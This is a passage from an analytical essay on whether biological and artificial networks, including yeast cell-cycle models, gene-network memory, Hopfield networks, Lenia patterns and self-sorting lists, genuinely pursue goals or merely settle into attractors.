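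The two animats raise the same difficulty for goals on a small scale. Both catch blocks perfectly, so if this is evidence of a goal, it is evidence that both have one. The animat without internal feedback may still have no goal, but its behaviour could not show this.

Defenders of the theory accept that networks without feedback can match the behaviour of networks with it, but maintain that those without it lack consciousness. Albantakis adds that integrated brains do more with fewer elements, and that evolution produced more integrated brains in a harder task, which involved telling four block sizes apart. This is a good reason to expect feedback in animals with limited resources. It doesn't show that feedback gives them goals, because being efficient is not the same as having a goal of one's own.

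Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, reply that the unfolding argument would also rule out theories that explain the mind by how it processes information, because different internal procedures can produce the same behaviour. They use the philosopher Ned Block's example of a robot that answers every question by looking up the answer in a vast table. Most people would deny that the robot is intelligent, even if its answers were perfect. If internal procedure can matter to intelligence, it is hard to see why internal structure could never matter to goals. But their argument does not establish whether Φ measures the right structure.

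Hanson and Walker's two pairs strengthen the criticism because they have the same number of states as well as the same pattern of transitions. Hanson and Walker argue that the pairs differ only in how one labels the states, so a measure of consciousness should give both the same value. But when the parts are physical things, the difference seems to be more than labelling. Forcing Y off in the AND/OR pair turns X off at the next step, but in the COPY/OR pair it has no effect on X. An experimenter could detect this difference without any theory of consciousness. Likewise, Ste9 is more than an arbitrary label, because it is a molecule that one can remove from a cell.

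The critics' conclusion therefore weakens the yeast study less than the argument about animats. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, allow that the theory may be a good theory of something, but not of consciousness. It could be a theory of how a network's parts depend on one another, which is all Marshall and colleagues need to compare the full network with its backbone. Albantakis's argument about animats needs more than this, because wiring alone doesn't establish that there is anyone for whom a goal could matter.

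In 2025, researchers signing as "IIT-Concerned" criticised integrated information theory (IIT), partly because it implies that some form of consciousness exists almost everywhere, and Tononi and colleagues replied. In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues defended the theory on this point. They consider its version of the view no stranger than the alternatives, and they suggest reserving the word "consciousness" for sufficiently complex causal structures. They also credit the theory with inspiring a useful clinical measure of how varied the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. The response is less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. But they regard this measure as a proxy for Φ, not an approximation to it, and other theories of consciousness can arguably explain the same results.

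Barrett and colleagues' main criticism is that Φ has no definite value for real physical systems, and that nobody has computed it for one. The calculation requires discrete states, and a next state that depends only on the present one. Brains, as researchers usually describe them, don't meet the second condition, because their past also affects what happens next. The calculation also fails for quantities that vary continuously without fixed limits, because it has to treat all states as equally likely. The Boolean yeast model meets both conditions by design, but real protein levels vary continuously. Barrett and colleagues take no position on whether anyone can repair the definition. Until someone does, the borders that Marshall and colleagues found apply only to the yeast model, and researchers can't use the theory to locate those of a living cell.

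## Can a network gain new target states from experience?

The target states described so far, such as G1 in yeast, were present in the system from the start. A network might also acquire a target state during its lifetime. A past stimulus could leave the network in a different state while every link stays the same, or experience could change the links. Researchers call both learning, although they affect a network's attractors differently.

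### Conditioning with fixed links

Pavlov's dogs at first salivated at food but not at the sound of a bell. After a dog had repeatedly heard the bell when it got food, the bell alone made it salivate. Psychologists call the food an *unconditioned stimulus*. The bell is a *neutral stimulus* before training and a *conditioned stimulus* afterwards.

In the patent application *Methods For Modulating The Function Of Biological Regulatory Networks*, Levin and Biswas (2022) explain how a network of on-off nodes could do something similar. Node U stands for the food, N for the bell and R for the response, and a fourth node, M, acts as memory. R turns on if U is on, or if N and M are both on. M turns on if U and N are on together, and stays on if it also activates itself.

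| Phase | U | N | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test U alone | on | off | off | on |
| Test N alone | off | on | off | off |
| Pair U with N | on | on | on | on |
| Test N alone again | off | on | on | on |

N has no effect on R before the pairing but switches R on after it. The rules are the same in every row, and the memory consists only of M being on.

This training creates no new attractor. While N is on and U is off, the network has two fixed points, one with M and R both off and one with both on. Both exist before training, and the pairing moves the network from one basin to the other, so N then leads to a different target state. Levin and Biswas describe the same process in a model with continuous concentrations, where the level of one substance must pass a "learning threshold" before N alone can produce a strong response, and pairing pushes it past that threshold.

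Memory of this kind usually depends on a positive circuit, because a network without one can't have several fixed points. Here, the positive circuit is M's activation of itself.

### How common is memory in models of real networks?

Biswas, Manicka and colleagues (2021), in *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, searched models of gene networks from many organisms for memory and predicted that the networks have several kinds, including Pavlovian conditioning. Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, surveyed protein and metabolic networks as well as gene networks and tested for five kinds of memory.

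| Kind of memory | Training | Sign of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | U alone | R stays changed after U ends |
| Pairing | U and N together | R stays changed after both end |
| Transfer | U alone | N now affects R |
| Associative | U and N together | N now affects R |
| Consolidation | U and N together | N affects R, but only after a delay |

The first kind requires very little. The fission yeast model has it, because a pulse of PP switches Cdc25 off and Cdc25 then stays off. So does a light switch, and Biswas and colleagues compare this kind to a latch. Associative memory comes closest to what Pavlov's dogs did, and it was rare in the first set of models. Levin and Biswas give results for 35 Boolean networks from a public database, and only two had it. One describes a protein involved in a childhood cancer, and the other describes how a type of immune cell develops.

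The 2022 survey used 35 models from a different database, with continuous quantities instead of on-off nodes. To stimulate a node, Biswas and colleagues held it at 100 times its normal maximum or a hundredth of its normal minimum. They counted R as responding if its average level at least doubled or fell by at least half. They tried every assignment of three nodes to the roles of U, N and R, and kept those in which U affected R but N did not. Of the 35 models, 31 showed some kind of memory, and three of the others had fewer than four nodes.

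The memories were fairly robust to some disturbances. With random noise in the simulations, 83 per cent of the models kept their memories, and the total amount of memory rose by about 20 per cent. The memories were less reliable over long delays. Of 30 models with the simplest kind of memory, twelve lost more than half of their memories, and eight lost all of them. When models were trained on one association and then a second, every model lost both.

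As a control, Biswas and colleagues generated 500 random networks of ten nodes, matched to the biological models on features such as the number of links. Most kinds of memory were more common in the biological models than in the random networks, and survived random changes to the links better. The researchers infer that memory does not come from network dynamics alone, and that evolution may have favoured it.

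That inference is weaker than it looks, because the difference could come from the equations rather than from evolution. The random networks used one standard equation for gene regulation, with strengths drawn at random from a wide range, whereas each biological model had its own equations and realistic values. Biologists also tend to publish models of circuits that do something interesting, such as switching or keeping time, so a database of published models is not a random sample of nature. The random networks also did better on one task. When trained on two associations at the same time, about half of them kept both, compared with two of the biological models.

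The two surveys also differ on which organisms' networks have more memory. Among the Boolean networks, those from vertebrates tended to have more than those from invertebrates. Whether a network showed memory in over half of the tests was enough to classify 80 per cent of them correctly as vertebrate or invertebrate. The 2022 survey found no such pattern.

### What have living cells done?

All of these results come from models. Biswas and colleagues simulated each network in isolation and note that it might behave differently inside an organism. Lissek (2025), reviewing learning and memory in molecular networks, also cites modelling studies as the evidence that gene networks can support associative memory.

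Cells can run a conditioning circuit if someone builds one into them. According to *Using Sub-Network Combinations to Scale Up an Enumeration Method*, Zhang and colleagues engineered one in living *E. coli* from two AND gates, an OR gate and a one-bit memory, exactly the parts that the four-node example above needs. However, the engineers decided in advance which two signals the bacteria could associate.

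*Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* describes a model and a design for implementing it in *E. coli*. The circuit can link an effective signal only to signals on a fixed list. The paper discusses this limit and argues that each item on the list can stand for a whole class of stimuli, namely everything that triggers the same chain of reactions. It also argues that to learn a completely new association, a bacterium would have to create a new class.

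There is also evidence from bacteria not engineered for the purpose. *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks* (2025) reports that *E. coli* associates stimuli that tend to occur in a particular order, starting for example with a rise in temperature. The crucial question in such cases is whether a single cell acquires the association in its lifetime or inherits it after selection has built it up over many generations.

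### Erasing a memory, and causal emergence

If a memory is only a state, another stimulus should be able to remove it. In the four-node network, anything that switches M off restores the original behaviour. *Synthetic associative learning in engineered multicellular consortia* (2017) simulates this for a group of engineered cells. A pulse of the chemical IPTG disables the protein that maintains the memory, and the cells can then learn the association again.

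*AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, a 2025 preprint, describes a method for finding such stimuli in models of natural networks and reports that the stimuli can erase selected memories without changing any link. It also reports that training increases a network's *causal emergence*, and that this increase remains after the memory is erased.

A system shows causal emergence if a coarser description of it reveals stronger causal effects than a finer one. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* distinguishes three ways to measure it. Erik Hoel, a co-author of the 2021 memory survey, introduced the one based on *effective information*. Effective information is the number of bits that the starting state provides about the next state when an experimenter puts the system into each of its states equally often.

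Suppose a system has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead at random to any one of those three, while state 4 always leads to itself. The effective information is 0.81 bits. If we group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A and B to B, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. It rises because the coarser description ignores the random movement inside A. *Consilience in Causation* describes this as error correction at the larger scale, and reports examples of causal emergence with every measure of causation it assessed.

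The preprint interprets the lasting gain as a kind of ratchet, in which forgetting does not undo learning's effect on the network's integration. It also found that networks with more causal emergence learned better. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* found a related correlation between emergence and success at prediction in a different kind of model.

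But if a gain remains after a memory is lost, that gain can't be what holds the memory. The ratchet also has a less dramatic possible explanation. Erasing an association requires only that N stop affecting R. Not every other node has to return to its value before training, so the network may be in a third state.

A rise in causal emergence also doesn't show that the network has become an agent with a goal. Like Φ, it describes how strongly causes and effects are connected, without identifying any state as the goal. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) argues that many scales of description can each contribute to a system's causal workings, so causal emergence may not even identify a single level at which the system acts.

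### Hopfield networks: storing a pattern in the links

Experience can also create an attractor that did not exist before, but for this the links have to change. The standard example is the *Hopfield network*, a simple model of memory. Its units take the values +1 and −1, and each link $w_{ij}$ has the same strength in both directions. Units update one at a time. Each adds up the values of the other units, multiplied by the strengths of the links, and takes the sign of the sum. If the sum is zero, it keeps its value. The network has an *energy*:

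$$E = -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Two linked units fit their link if they have the same value and the link is positive, or opposite values and the link is negative. Each pair that fits lowers the energy. A unit changes only when that improves its overall fit with the others, so an update never raises the energy. The energy therefore falls until no single change can lower it further. The yeast models have one-way links, so they are not guaranteed to have such an energy.

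Suppose a network has three units with $w_{12} = 1$ and $w_{13} = w_{23} = -1$. In the pattern (+,+,−), all three pairs match the signs of their links and the energy is −3. If something flips the third unit, only the first pair still matches and the energy rises to +1. The third unit's input is then $-1 - 1 = -2$, so it returns to −1 and restores the pattern.

These links can come from experience. If all three start at zero, every state is a fixed point. The units are then held at (+,+,−) while *Hebb's rule* changes each link by an amount proportional to $s_i s_j$. This makes links between units that agree more positive and links between units that disagree more negative. A step of size 1 gives the three links above. Four of the eight states now lead to (+,+,−), so a single experience has made it a target state. The other four lead to its mirror image (−,−,+), even though the units were never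 held in that state.

A larger network can store several patterns. *A neural network-based model framework for cell-fate decisions and development* applies this idea to gene expression, with one stored pattern and one basin for each stage of a cell's development. The model is a more detailed version of Kauffman's proposal that cell types are attractors.

### Networks that learn from their own end states

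In the three-unit example, someone outside the network imposed the pattern. The computer scientist Richard Watson and colleagues have studied networks that instead apply Hebb's rule to the states they settle into on their own. They call these networks *self-modelling*.

A network of six units is enough to show the effect. The units form two groups of three, with links of strength 2 inside each group and strength 1 between the groups. The best states, in which all six units agree, have an energy of −21. The network also has two poor attractors, in which each group agrees internally but the groups have opposite values. Their energy is higher, at −3, yet the network stays there because each unit's links to its two partners outweigh its links to the three units in the other group, by 4 to 3. If every starting state is equally likely and the units update in random order, 7/8 of runs end in a best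 state and 1/8 in a poor one.

The network now settles repeatedly from random starting states, and after each run every link changes by $0.1\, s_i s_j$. Links inside the groups grow after every run. Links between the groups grow after a good run and shrink after a poor one, so they also grow on average because good runs are more common. After 36 good runs and 5 poor ones, the links inside the groups have a strength of 6.1 and those between the groups 4.1. When the network is in a poor state, a unit now receives 12.2 from its partners and 12.3 in the opposite direction from the other group, so it flips. All 64 starting states now lead to a best state.

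The table follows the trained network out of a poor state. The original energy still measures how well each state solves the original problem.

| State (group 1, group 2) | Original energy | Energy after training |
|---|---|---|
| +++, −−− | −3 | +0.3 |
| +++, +−− | −1 | +0.1 |
| +++, ++− | −7 | −24.5 |
| +++, +++ | −21 | −73.5 |

The untrained network never takes the first step because it makes things worse by the original measure. To an observer who knew only the original problem, the trained network would seem to accept a short-term loss for a later gain. But each unit still responds to its present input, without predicting the gain, and the first step goes downhill after training.

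The method works here because the best states already had the larger basins, so the network learned mostly from good examples. The network also has to learn slowly. If each learning step were 2 instead of 0.1 and the first run ended with the groups opposed, the links between the groups would drop to −1, and 7/8 of later runs would end the same way.

Watson's group claims that learning can do more than strengthen the end states a network often reaches. Hebb's rule records pairs of units rather than whole states, so a network can combine pairs that recur in different end states into a state it has never visited. This is a form of generalisation, and it can be wrong.

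### Natural induction

Buckley, Lewens and colleagues, including Watson, argue in *Natural Induction* (2024) that many physical systems follow a rule similar to Hebb's without a designer or evolution supplying it. A pair of units contributes $-w_{ij} s_i s_j$ to the energy. If the link between them yields in whichever direction lowers the energy, $w_{ij}$ increases when the units agree and decreases when they disagree. Paper is an everyday example of a structure that yields to use, because a crease makes the same fold easier next time.

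Buckley and colleagues simulated masses joined by springs that are slightly plastic. If something holds such a spring stretched, its natural length $l$ slowly drifts towards its present length $r$:

$$\frac{dl}{dt} = \frac{k}{\gamma_m}(r - l)$$

Here $k$ is the stiffness and $\gamma_m$ sets how slowly the spring yields. The masses settle quickly, the springs give way a little, and an occasional shock scatters the masses again. Over many shocks, the system settles into better and better arrangements, some of them extremely rare among the arrangements it could reach by running downhill alone. Buckley and colleagues call this *adaptation by natural induction*, and conclude that natural selection is not the only possible source of spontaneous adaptation.

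They count a system as adaptive only if it finds better solutions as it gains experience. Settling into a low-energy state is not enough, since a ball rolling downhill also does that. They also judge the solutions by the original springs. This is necessary because springs that have yielded are under less stress in almost any position the masses have held for a while.

In the first set of simulations, the system gets better at solving the problem defined by its springs' original lengths. But the springs change along the way, and the system settles according to its present springs. The original lengths survive only in the researchers' records, which raises a problem for calling the better solutions the system's goals. A second set of simulations avoids this difficulty by coupling the springs to a separate problem that stays fixed, so the problem the system gets better at still exists in the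 world.

*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* uses similar ideas to argue that the whole can have abilities that its parts lack. It discusses a social network model in which each agent maximises its own utility, and conflicts of interest usually keep the agents from reaching the arrangement with the highest total utility. The six-unit network can be stuck in a poor state in a similar way, because no unit can gain by changing alone. The article argues that past experience does not fully determine the internal organisation needed to generalise, so problem-solving ability belongs to the history of the whole system, not to its parts, training or environment.

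This is a reasonable answer to where the ability resides, but it assumes that the system is solving a problem. Low energy is a solution for the agents in the social network because the model gives them interests. Masses on springs have no interests, so we would need a further argument to show that low energy is a solution for them.

### Is a learned target state closer to a stored goal?

When the links stay fixed, the network stores a record of what has occurred rather than a goal. When M is on, it records that U and N occurred together, but it doesn't describe the state that the network will reach next.

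Hebb's rule comes closer. In the three-unit network, $w_{12} = 1$ records that the first two units agreed during training, and the two negative links record that the third differed from both. Anyone can read the pattern from the links without running the network, though they can't tell which of its two mirror images was used in training. The units also use those links at every update. But unlike a thermostat, which compares the measured temperature with a set temperature, the network has no unit that compares its present state with the pattern and no part that measures its energy.

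Learning isn't essential, because natural selection or an engineer could produce the same links and the network would behave identically. PP's links in the fission yeast model are an inherited example, and one can partly read off G1 from them.

Learning gives us a reason to say that the links are *about* a particular pattern, since that pattern caused them. But the network returns to the mirror image, (−,−,+), just as reliably as to the original pattern, (+,+,−), which makes it harder to say that the network is trying to get back to what it experienced.

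## How can one test whether a system pursues a state or merely ends in it?

Some researchers use behavioural tests from the study of animals to find out whether a network is trying to get back to a state, because its links alone don't show this. In a *displacement experiment*, they move an animal away from where it was heading, for example by releasing a homing pigeon in an unfamiliar place, and record whether it still arrives. In a *barrier experiment*, they block its way. Together, these tests cover Nagel's plasticity and persistence.

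The barrier test goes back at least to the psychologist William James, who in 1890 compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he finds a way round or over it.

### What pushes and walls can show

If a system's next state depends only on its present one, a push just gives it a new starting state. The system returns to its old end state exactly when the new state lies in the same basin. Noise amounts to many small pushes, so the same holds once the noise stops. Passing these tests therefore shows only that the basin is wide enough for the disturbances used. The three-part network passes every push test because all eight of its states lead to 000.

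A wall changes how the system moves for as long as the wall is there. Suppose a marble slides through honey, too slowly to have any momentum, in a round bowl whose height at the point $(x, y)$ is $x^2 + y^2$. It starts at (4, 2) and heads straight for the bottom at (0, 0), but meets a wall along the line $x = 2$. The marble slides along the wall towards $y = 0$, because that way is still downhill. If the wall ends at $y = 0.5$, the marble slides past it and reaches the bottom. If the wall continues to $y = -0.5$, the marble stops at (2, 0), where the height is 4, because it would have to climb to a height of 4.25 to get round.

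Even a marble passes some barrier tests, but it fails when every route around the barrier leads uphill. Romeo, by contrast, will walk away from Juliet for a while to reach her.

Whether a system moves uphill depends on the quantity one measures. A moving marble can roll over a low ridge, gaining height while losing total energy to friction. In a deterministic network on its way to a fixed point, the number of steps remaining falls by one at every step, even if the route looks roundabout. A fair test therefore requires choosing a quantity that always falls in undisturbed runs, then adding a barrier and checking whether the system ever moves in a way that increases that quantity.

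Failing a test also doesn't always show that a system lacks a goal. If an experimenter switches A on in the three-part network and holds C off, the network stops at 110, because only C can turn A off. There is no other route to 000, so the result doesn't show whether the network pursues that state, just as Romeo's failure to leave a locked cell doesn't show whether he wants to leave. Some animals fail displacement tests although they clearly have a goal. A desert ant finds its way home partly by keeping track of its own movements. If someone picks it up and moves it, it runs in the direction that would have been right before the move, and misses the nest.

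### Testing 30 biological networks

In *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks*, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of test to computer models of gene, protein and metabolic networks. They define a goal as a steady state that a system "expends effort to reach" despite interventions or barriers. They say this doesn't imply purpose, by which they mean an agent's ability to think about its own goals, and they don't claim that the networks can reset their goals. However, their tests measure where each run ends and don't measure effort.

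They took 30 models with continuous quantities from a public database. In each model they observed two nodes at a time and counted each pair as a separate system. This gave 432 systems, but many are different views of the same network.

The first step was to find the end states with a "curiosity search", a method from robotics. The search starts with random runs. It then picks a random target within or slightly beyond the region of end points found so far and selects the earlier run that ended nearest to it. It slightly changes that run's starting state and runs the network again. The target exists only in the search program and has no effect on how the network behaves once a run begins.

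Etcheverry and colleagues measured progress by drawing a small disc around each end point and adding up the area covered. On average, curiosity search covered significantly more area in about 290 runs than random search did in 900. Random search did badly in networks where a large range of starting states leads to nearly the same end point, because most of its runs ended there. In some other systems, it did just as well as curiosity search.

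They then selected 45 runs from each system, a tenth of those that curiosity search had made, and disturbed each run in three ways. Noise altered the levels of the nodes at regular intervals. Pushes suddenly shifted the two observed nodes. Walls were force fields placed across the path that the network would otherwise have taken, and they slowed or reversed movement into the wall but left movement along it unchanged. Each kind of disturbance had six settings, with three random trials per setting, so every run had 54 disturbed versions, making about a million disturbed runs in all.

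The score for each end state is its *sensitivity*, the average distance by which the disturbances shift the end point, relative to the size of the undisturbed path:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\lVert z_p - z\rVert}{\text{extent of the undisturbed path}}$$

Here $z$ is the original end point, $z_p$ is the end point after disturbance $p$, and $P$ is the number of disturbances. A score of zero means the network ended at the same point after every disturbance. Etcheverry and colleagues describe examples from both ends of the range.

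| Disturbance | A very sensitive system | A very robust system |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Model 10, nodes 3 and 7: noise easily diverted most runs | Model 52, nodes 4 and 7: nearly always reached its original end point |
| Pushes | Model 647, nodes 2 and 10: pushed runs usually followed a path parallel to the original and ended elsewhere | Model 284, nodes 4 and 6: kept returning to its original path |
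| Walls | Model 84, nodes 4 and 6: walls usually blocked or diverted it | Model 272, nodes 2 and 3: nearly always returned to its original path |

The median sensitivity was fairly low. Etcheverry and colleagues were especially impressed by networks that followed paths with several loops and detours and still reached their end states despite pushes or walls. But these loops are part of the networks' normal paths, not ways of getting round an obstacle.

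The wall test is also easier to pass than it looks, because the walls exist only in the plane of the two observed nodes and a network may have many other nodes. While a wall blocks the observed pair, the other nodes keep changing, which can alter the pair's direction and take it past the end of the wall. A network can therefore get round a wall without ever moving uphill in its full set of variables.

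### How much correction does a low score show?

A system can get a low score without correcting the disturbance. Suppose a substance X turns into Y and Y turns back into X at the same rate. These reactions don't change the total amount, and the mixture settles when half of it is X and half is Y. If it starts with 1 unit of X and no Y, it ends at (0.5, 0.5). If someone adds 0.1 units of X before it settles, it ends at (0.55, 0.55).

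The end point has shifted by 0.07. Since the original path was 0.71 long, the sensitivity is only 0.1. Dividing the size of the push by the same length gives 0.14. Most of the push therefore remains in the end state, and the reduction comes only from sharing the extra substance between X and Y. The system has no process for removing the surplus, whereas the kidneys remove excess water when someone drinks too much.

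Etcheverry and colleagues used single pushes of 5, 10 and 15 per cent of the extent of the undisturbed path. A system that stayed where the push left it would score about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 respectively, so a low score is evidence of correction only if it is well below the size of the push.

The reaction between X and Y has a different end state for every total amount, so its end states form a continuous line. Many of the biological models seem to behave similarly. Etcheverry and colleagues define a network's *versatility* as the share of the space that its end points cover, and the average for the human networks was 0.238. A single end point covers at most about 0.0065 of the space, so a network with that score would need at least 37 end points. A continuous range of end states is a more natural explanation than 37 isolated attractors. It would also explain the parallel paths in model 647,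 because a push in the X and Y example moves the mixture from the line $x + y = 1$ to the parallel line $x + y = 1.1$.

Etcheverry and colleagues also chose systems in a way that favoured variety in end states. They ran each candidate from 50 random starting states and dropped it if the end points fell into too few separate regions, roughly four or fewer. They excluded any system in which a substantial share of runs kept cycling or failed to settle. This was reasonable for a study of how many end states a network can reach, but it removed networks that reach the same end state from every starting state, which are the strongest candidates for having a single target state.

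The same filter complicated the comparison with chance, because none of the 300 random networks they generated had enough end states to pass it. They relaxed the filter and chose the most versatile random networks, but these still had versatility scores below 0.026, whereas the averages for different groups of organisms ranged from 0.117 to 0.238. They suggest that evolution may have produced the difference, but acknowledge that the equation they used for the random networks limits how many end states those networks can have. They reported only versatility for the random networks, so sensitivity has no comparable baseline.

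In the published peer reviews of the work by Etcheverry and colleagues, one reviewer doubted that the search finds a network's true goal states and asked for a test on a model whose steady states are already known. Etcheverry and colleagues added two such tests, and the search found the right answers in both. One test used a small metabolic model that has a single steady state when certain substances are held constant. When they let those substances vary, as in the main study, the model has a range of steady states. They made the same kind of change in nine of the 30 models. Whether a network has one "goal" or many can thus depend on what the modeller chooses to hold constant.

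The study matches terms from dynamical systems theory with terms from behavioural science. The same reviewer objected that "controllability", "trainability" and "versatility" mean different things. Etcheverry and colleagues agreed that the terms are not exactly equivalent, but kept the comparison because all three concern the range of states a system can reach. The objection seems right, because controllability concerns only what someone outside can make a network do, as with the control kernel in yeast.

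The word "goal" has a similar problem. The reviewer used "goal states" for attractors that can be calculated from a model's equations, and calling them "steady states" would not change any result in the study. A robust steady state also does not have to benefit the cell. In a model of a signalling pathway with the proteins ERK and RKIP, six of the ten most robust runs ended with high ERK and low RKIP, a combination often linked to tumours.

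### Sorting numbers around a defect

A simpler system makes it easier to see whether getting past an obstacle requires anything new. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, used standard methods for sorting a list of numbers because these cannot contain an undiscovered mechanism. Normally one central program moves all the numbers, but in their version each number, called a cell, follows its own rule. In the "bubble" version, for example, a cell compares itself with its neighbours and swaps places with one if the two are in the wrong order.

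Some cells are defective, or "frozen". A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is. Zhang and colleagues found that when some cells were defective, lists of independent cells sorted themselves more reliably than the centrally controlled versions.

How well a list can be sorted despite a defect depends on which swaps its rule allows. Suppose the 2 in the list 3, 2, 1 is frozen so that it can't move. It is already in the right place, so swapping the other two numbers would sort the list. But in the bubble version, cells swap only with their neighbours, so neither the 3 nor the 1 can get past the 2, and the list stays as it is. In the selection version, a cell can swap with the cell in the position it is due to take, even if that cell is distant, so the 1 changes places with the 3 and the list is sorted.

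Zhang and colleagues also report that the lists temporarily became less sorted while getting round a defect. They call this *delayed gratification*, and it sounds like Romeo walking away from Juliet. They measure *sortedness* as the share of numbers that are larger than the number to their left, counting the first number as correct. But this measure can also fall without a defect, for example when the ordinary bubble method sorts four numbers.

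| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues score delayed gratification by subtracting the fall in sortedness from the gain that follows it and dividing the result by the fall. Here sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so the score is $(50 - 25)/25 = 1$. But the last column, which counts all pairs in the wrong order, including numbers that are not neighbours, falls at every step.

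In the bubble version, every swap exchanges two neighbours that are in the wrong order, so it reduces this count by exactly one, with or without frozen cells. If sortedness falls further when some cells are frozen, the defects have changed the route the list takes, but no swap has ever increased the count. Zhang and colleagues are right that nobody wrote a rule for delayed gratification, but here the swapping rule produces only a dip in one particular measure of progress.

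### Lenia patterns and missing information

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, tested a system in which the obstacle is a lack of information. Lenia is a *continuous cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that each hold a value between 0 and 1 and all update by the same rule. Each cell takes a weighted average of the values around it, $U_t$, and a fixed function $G$ turns that average into growth or decay:

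$$A_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(A_t + \Delta t \cdot G(U_t)\big)$$

$A_t$ is the cell's current value, $\Delta t$ is the time step, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. With suitable rules and starting values, some patterns keep their shape while moving across the grid.

Cool and colleagues hid parts of the grid. A cell near a hidden region leaves the hidden cells out of its average and gives more weight to the rest. If four neighbours with equal weights have the values 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5. Hiding the two zeros raises the average to 1. The hidden region changes the growth of cells near it and so can distort or destroy a pattern, even though it exerts no force.

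Cool and colleagues tested four patterns in ten environments, starting each from the centre in 360 directions and running it for up to 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from hidden regions, although nobody had written a rule for this. They named the behaviour *agnosiophobia*, or fear of the unknown. The pattern O2u did this best. When a hidden region came within range on its right, it turned left, turning more sharply as it got closer. K4s often moved along the edge of a region and then left quickly in a new direction. After some head-on encounters, it collapsed into an oscillating shape and came out facing the other way. K6s mostly moved along the edges. The fourth pattern, S1s, died on contact with a hidden region.

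In a second experiment, Cool and colleagues hid a block of three by three cells at each point of each pattern in turn. Hiding part of one side generally made the pattern turn toward the other side. This makes it unlikely that avoidance appears in runs like these only because patterns that turn away outlast the others.

In the second experiment, large turns also happened only when a pattern took a long time to recover and became badly distorted on the way, though many long, distorted recoveries produced hardly any turn. The places where a block caused the largest turns were next to the places where it killed the pattern. In O2u, the areas that cause turning are ahead of most of the lethal ones in the direction of travel, so the pattern usually turns before a hidden region reaches a lethal spot. In S1s, most of the front is lethal. No block killed K6s, and its turns were weak.

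Cool and colleagues explain these results by the shape of the basin. The attractor is a family of states with the same form but different positions and headings. A disturbed pattern returns to its form but may end up with a different heading. They call this *partial equifinality*, where equifinality means reaching the same end from different beginnings. A pattern can therefore turn only if its heading can change without destroying the pattern and disturbances actually change the heading. S1s meets the first condition but barely meets the second.

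This explains why a pattern can turn but not why it turns away from danger. Cool and colleagues acknowledge that the direction depends on the particular pattern and could have been different. A pattern that turned towards hidden regions could have the same free heading and an equally wide basin, but it would soon die. The direction of the turn is therefore a finding about these patterns that the width of the basin doesn't explain.

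Turning away from an obstacle is not enough to show that a system is pursuing something. A ball rolling towards a smooth bump slightly to its right veers left, and a ball that meets the bump head-on may roll back. Unlike the ball, the Lenia patterns rebuild their form after severe distortion, but this is recovery within a basin, like a network's return after a push. Cool and colleagues suggest that keeping this form is "perhaps" the patterns' goal, and they would allow for goals even in a system like Lenia that has no flow of energy.

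### The experimenter's choice of state

In all three studies, the researchers decided which differences between states matter. Etcheverry and colleagues acknowledge that the spaces in which they observe the networks depend on the observer. The fission yeast model shows how much this choice can change a result. In all twelve of its fixed points, the complex and Slp1 are off. If an experimenter watches only these two nodes and flips Ste9 while the network rests in G1, neither node changes and the sensitivity is zero, even though the network is now in a different fixed point.

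Etcheverry and colleagues reduced this risk by observing many pairs of nodes, but researchers can't detect changes elsewhere in the network by observing a single pair. A stricter test would compare the end states of all the nodes. That might be too strict, because a cell can tolerate changes in many of its proteins, so researchers would still have to decide which changes matter to the cell.

The distance measure in the Lenia study sorts a pattern's active values from highest to lowest and compares that list with a typical one for the same pattern. It ignores where the values are on the grid, so it could not detect a rearrangement of them. Cool and colleagues report that it reliably separates intact patterns from dead, exploded or transformed ones, which is enough for their purpose. The measure also deliberately ignores heading, so K4s counts as fully recovered when it reverses and regains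 its form. If the measure included heading, the same run would count as a failure to return. The experiment can show which features of a pattern survive a disturbance, but the researchers chose to treat form rather than heading as the possible goal.

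## What separates pursuing a goal from a marble settling in a bowl?

Hardly anyone would say that a marble in a bowl is trying to reach the bottom, yet it has both of Nagel's marks of goal-directedness. It shows plasticity by reaching the bottom from any side, and persistence by returning there when pushed.

Bedau gives two reasons not to accept that the marble has a goal. First, "goal-directed" would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing, as Nagel himself conceded. Second, faulty systems would have the wrong goals. If a thermostat with a bad sensor reliably kept a room five degrees too warm, the warmer temperature would count as its goal.

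The possibility of failure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from a marble settling either. Babcock and McShea (2022) argue that trying implies the possibility of failure, since a lion that always caught the gazelle would have no need to try. But a marble can also fail to reach the bottom if a wall in the bowl stops it halfway. Some other criterion has to exclude the marble, and philosophers and scientists have proposed at least six.

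### Independent variables

Nagel's solution was *orthogonality*, a condition he took from Gerd Sommerhoff's 1950 work. It requires the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur at the same time as any value of the others.

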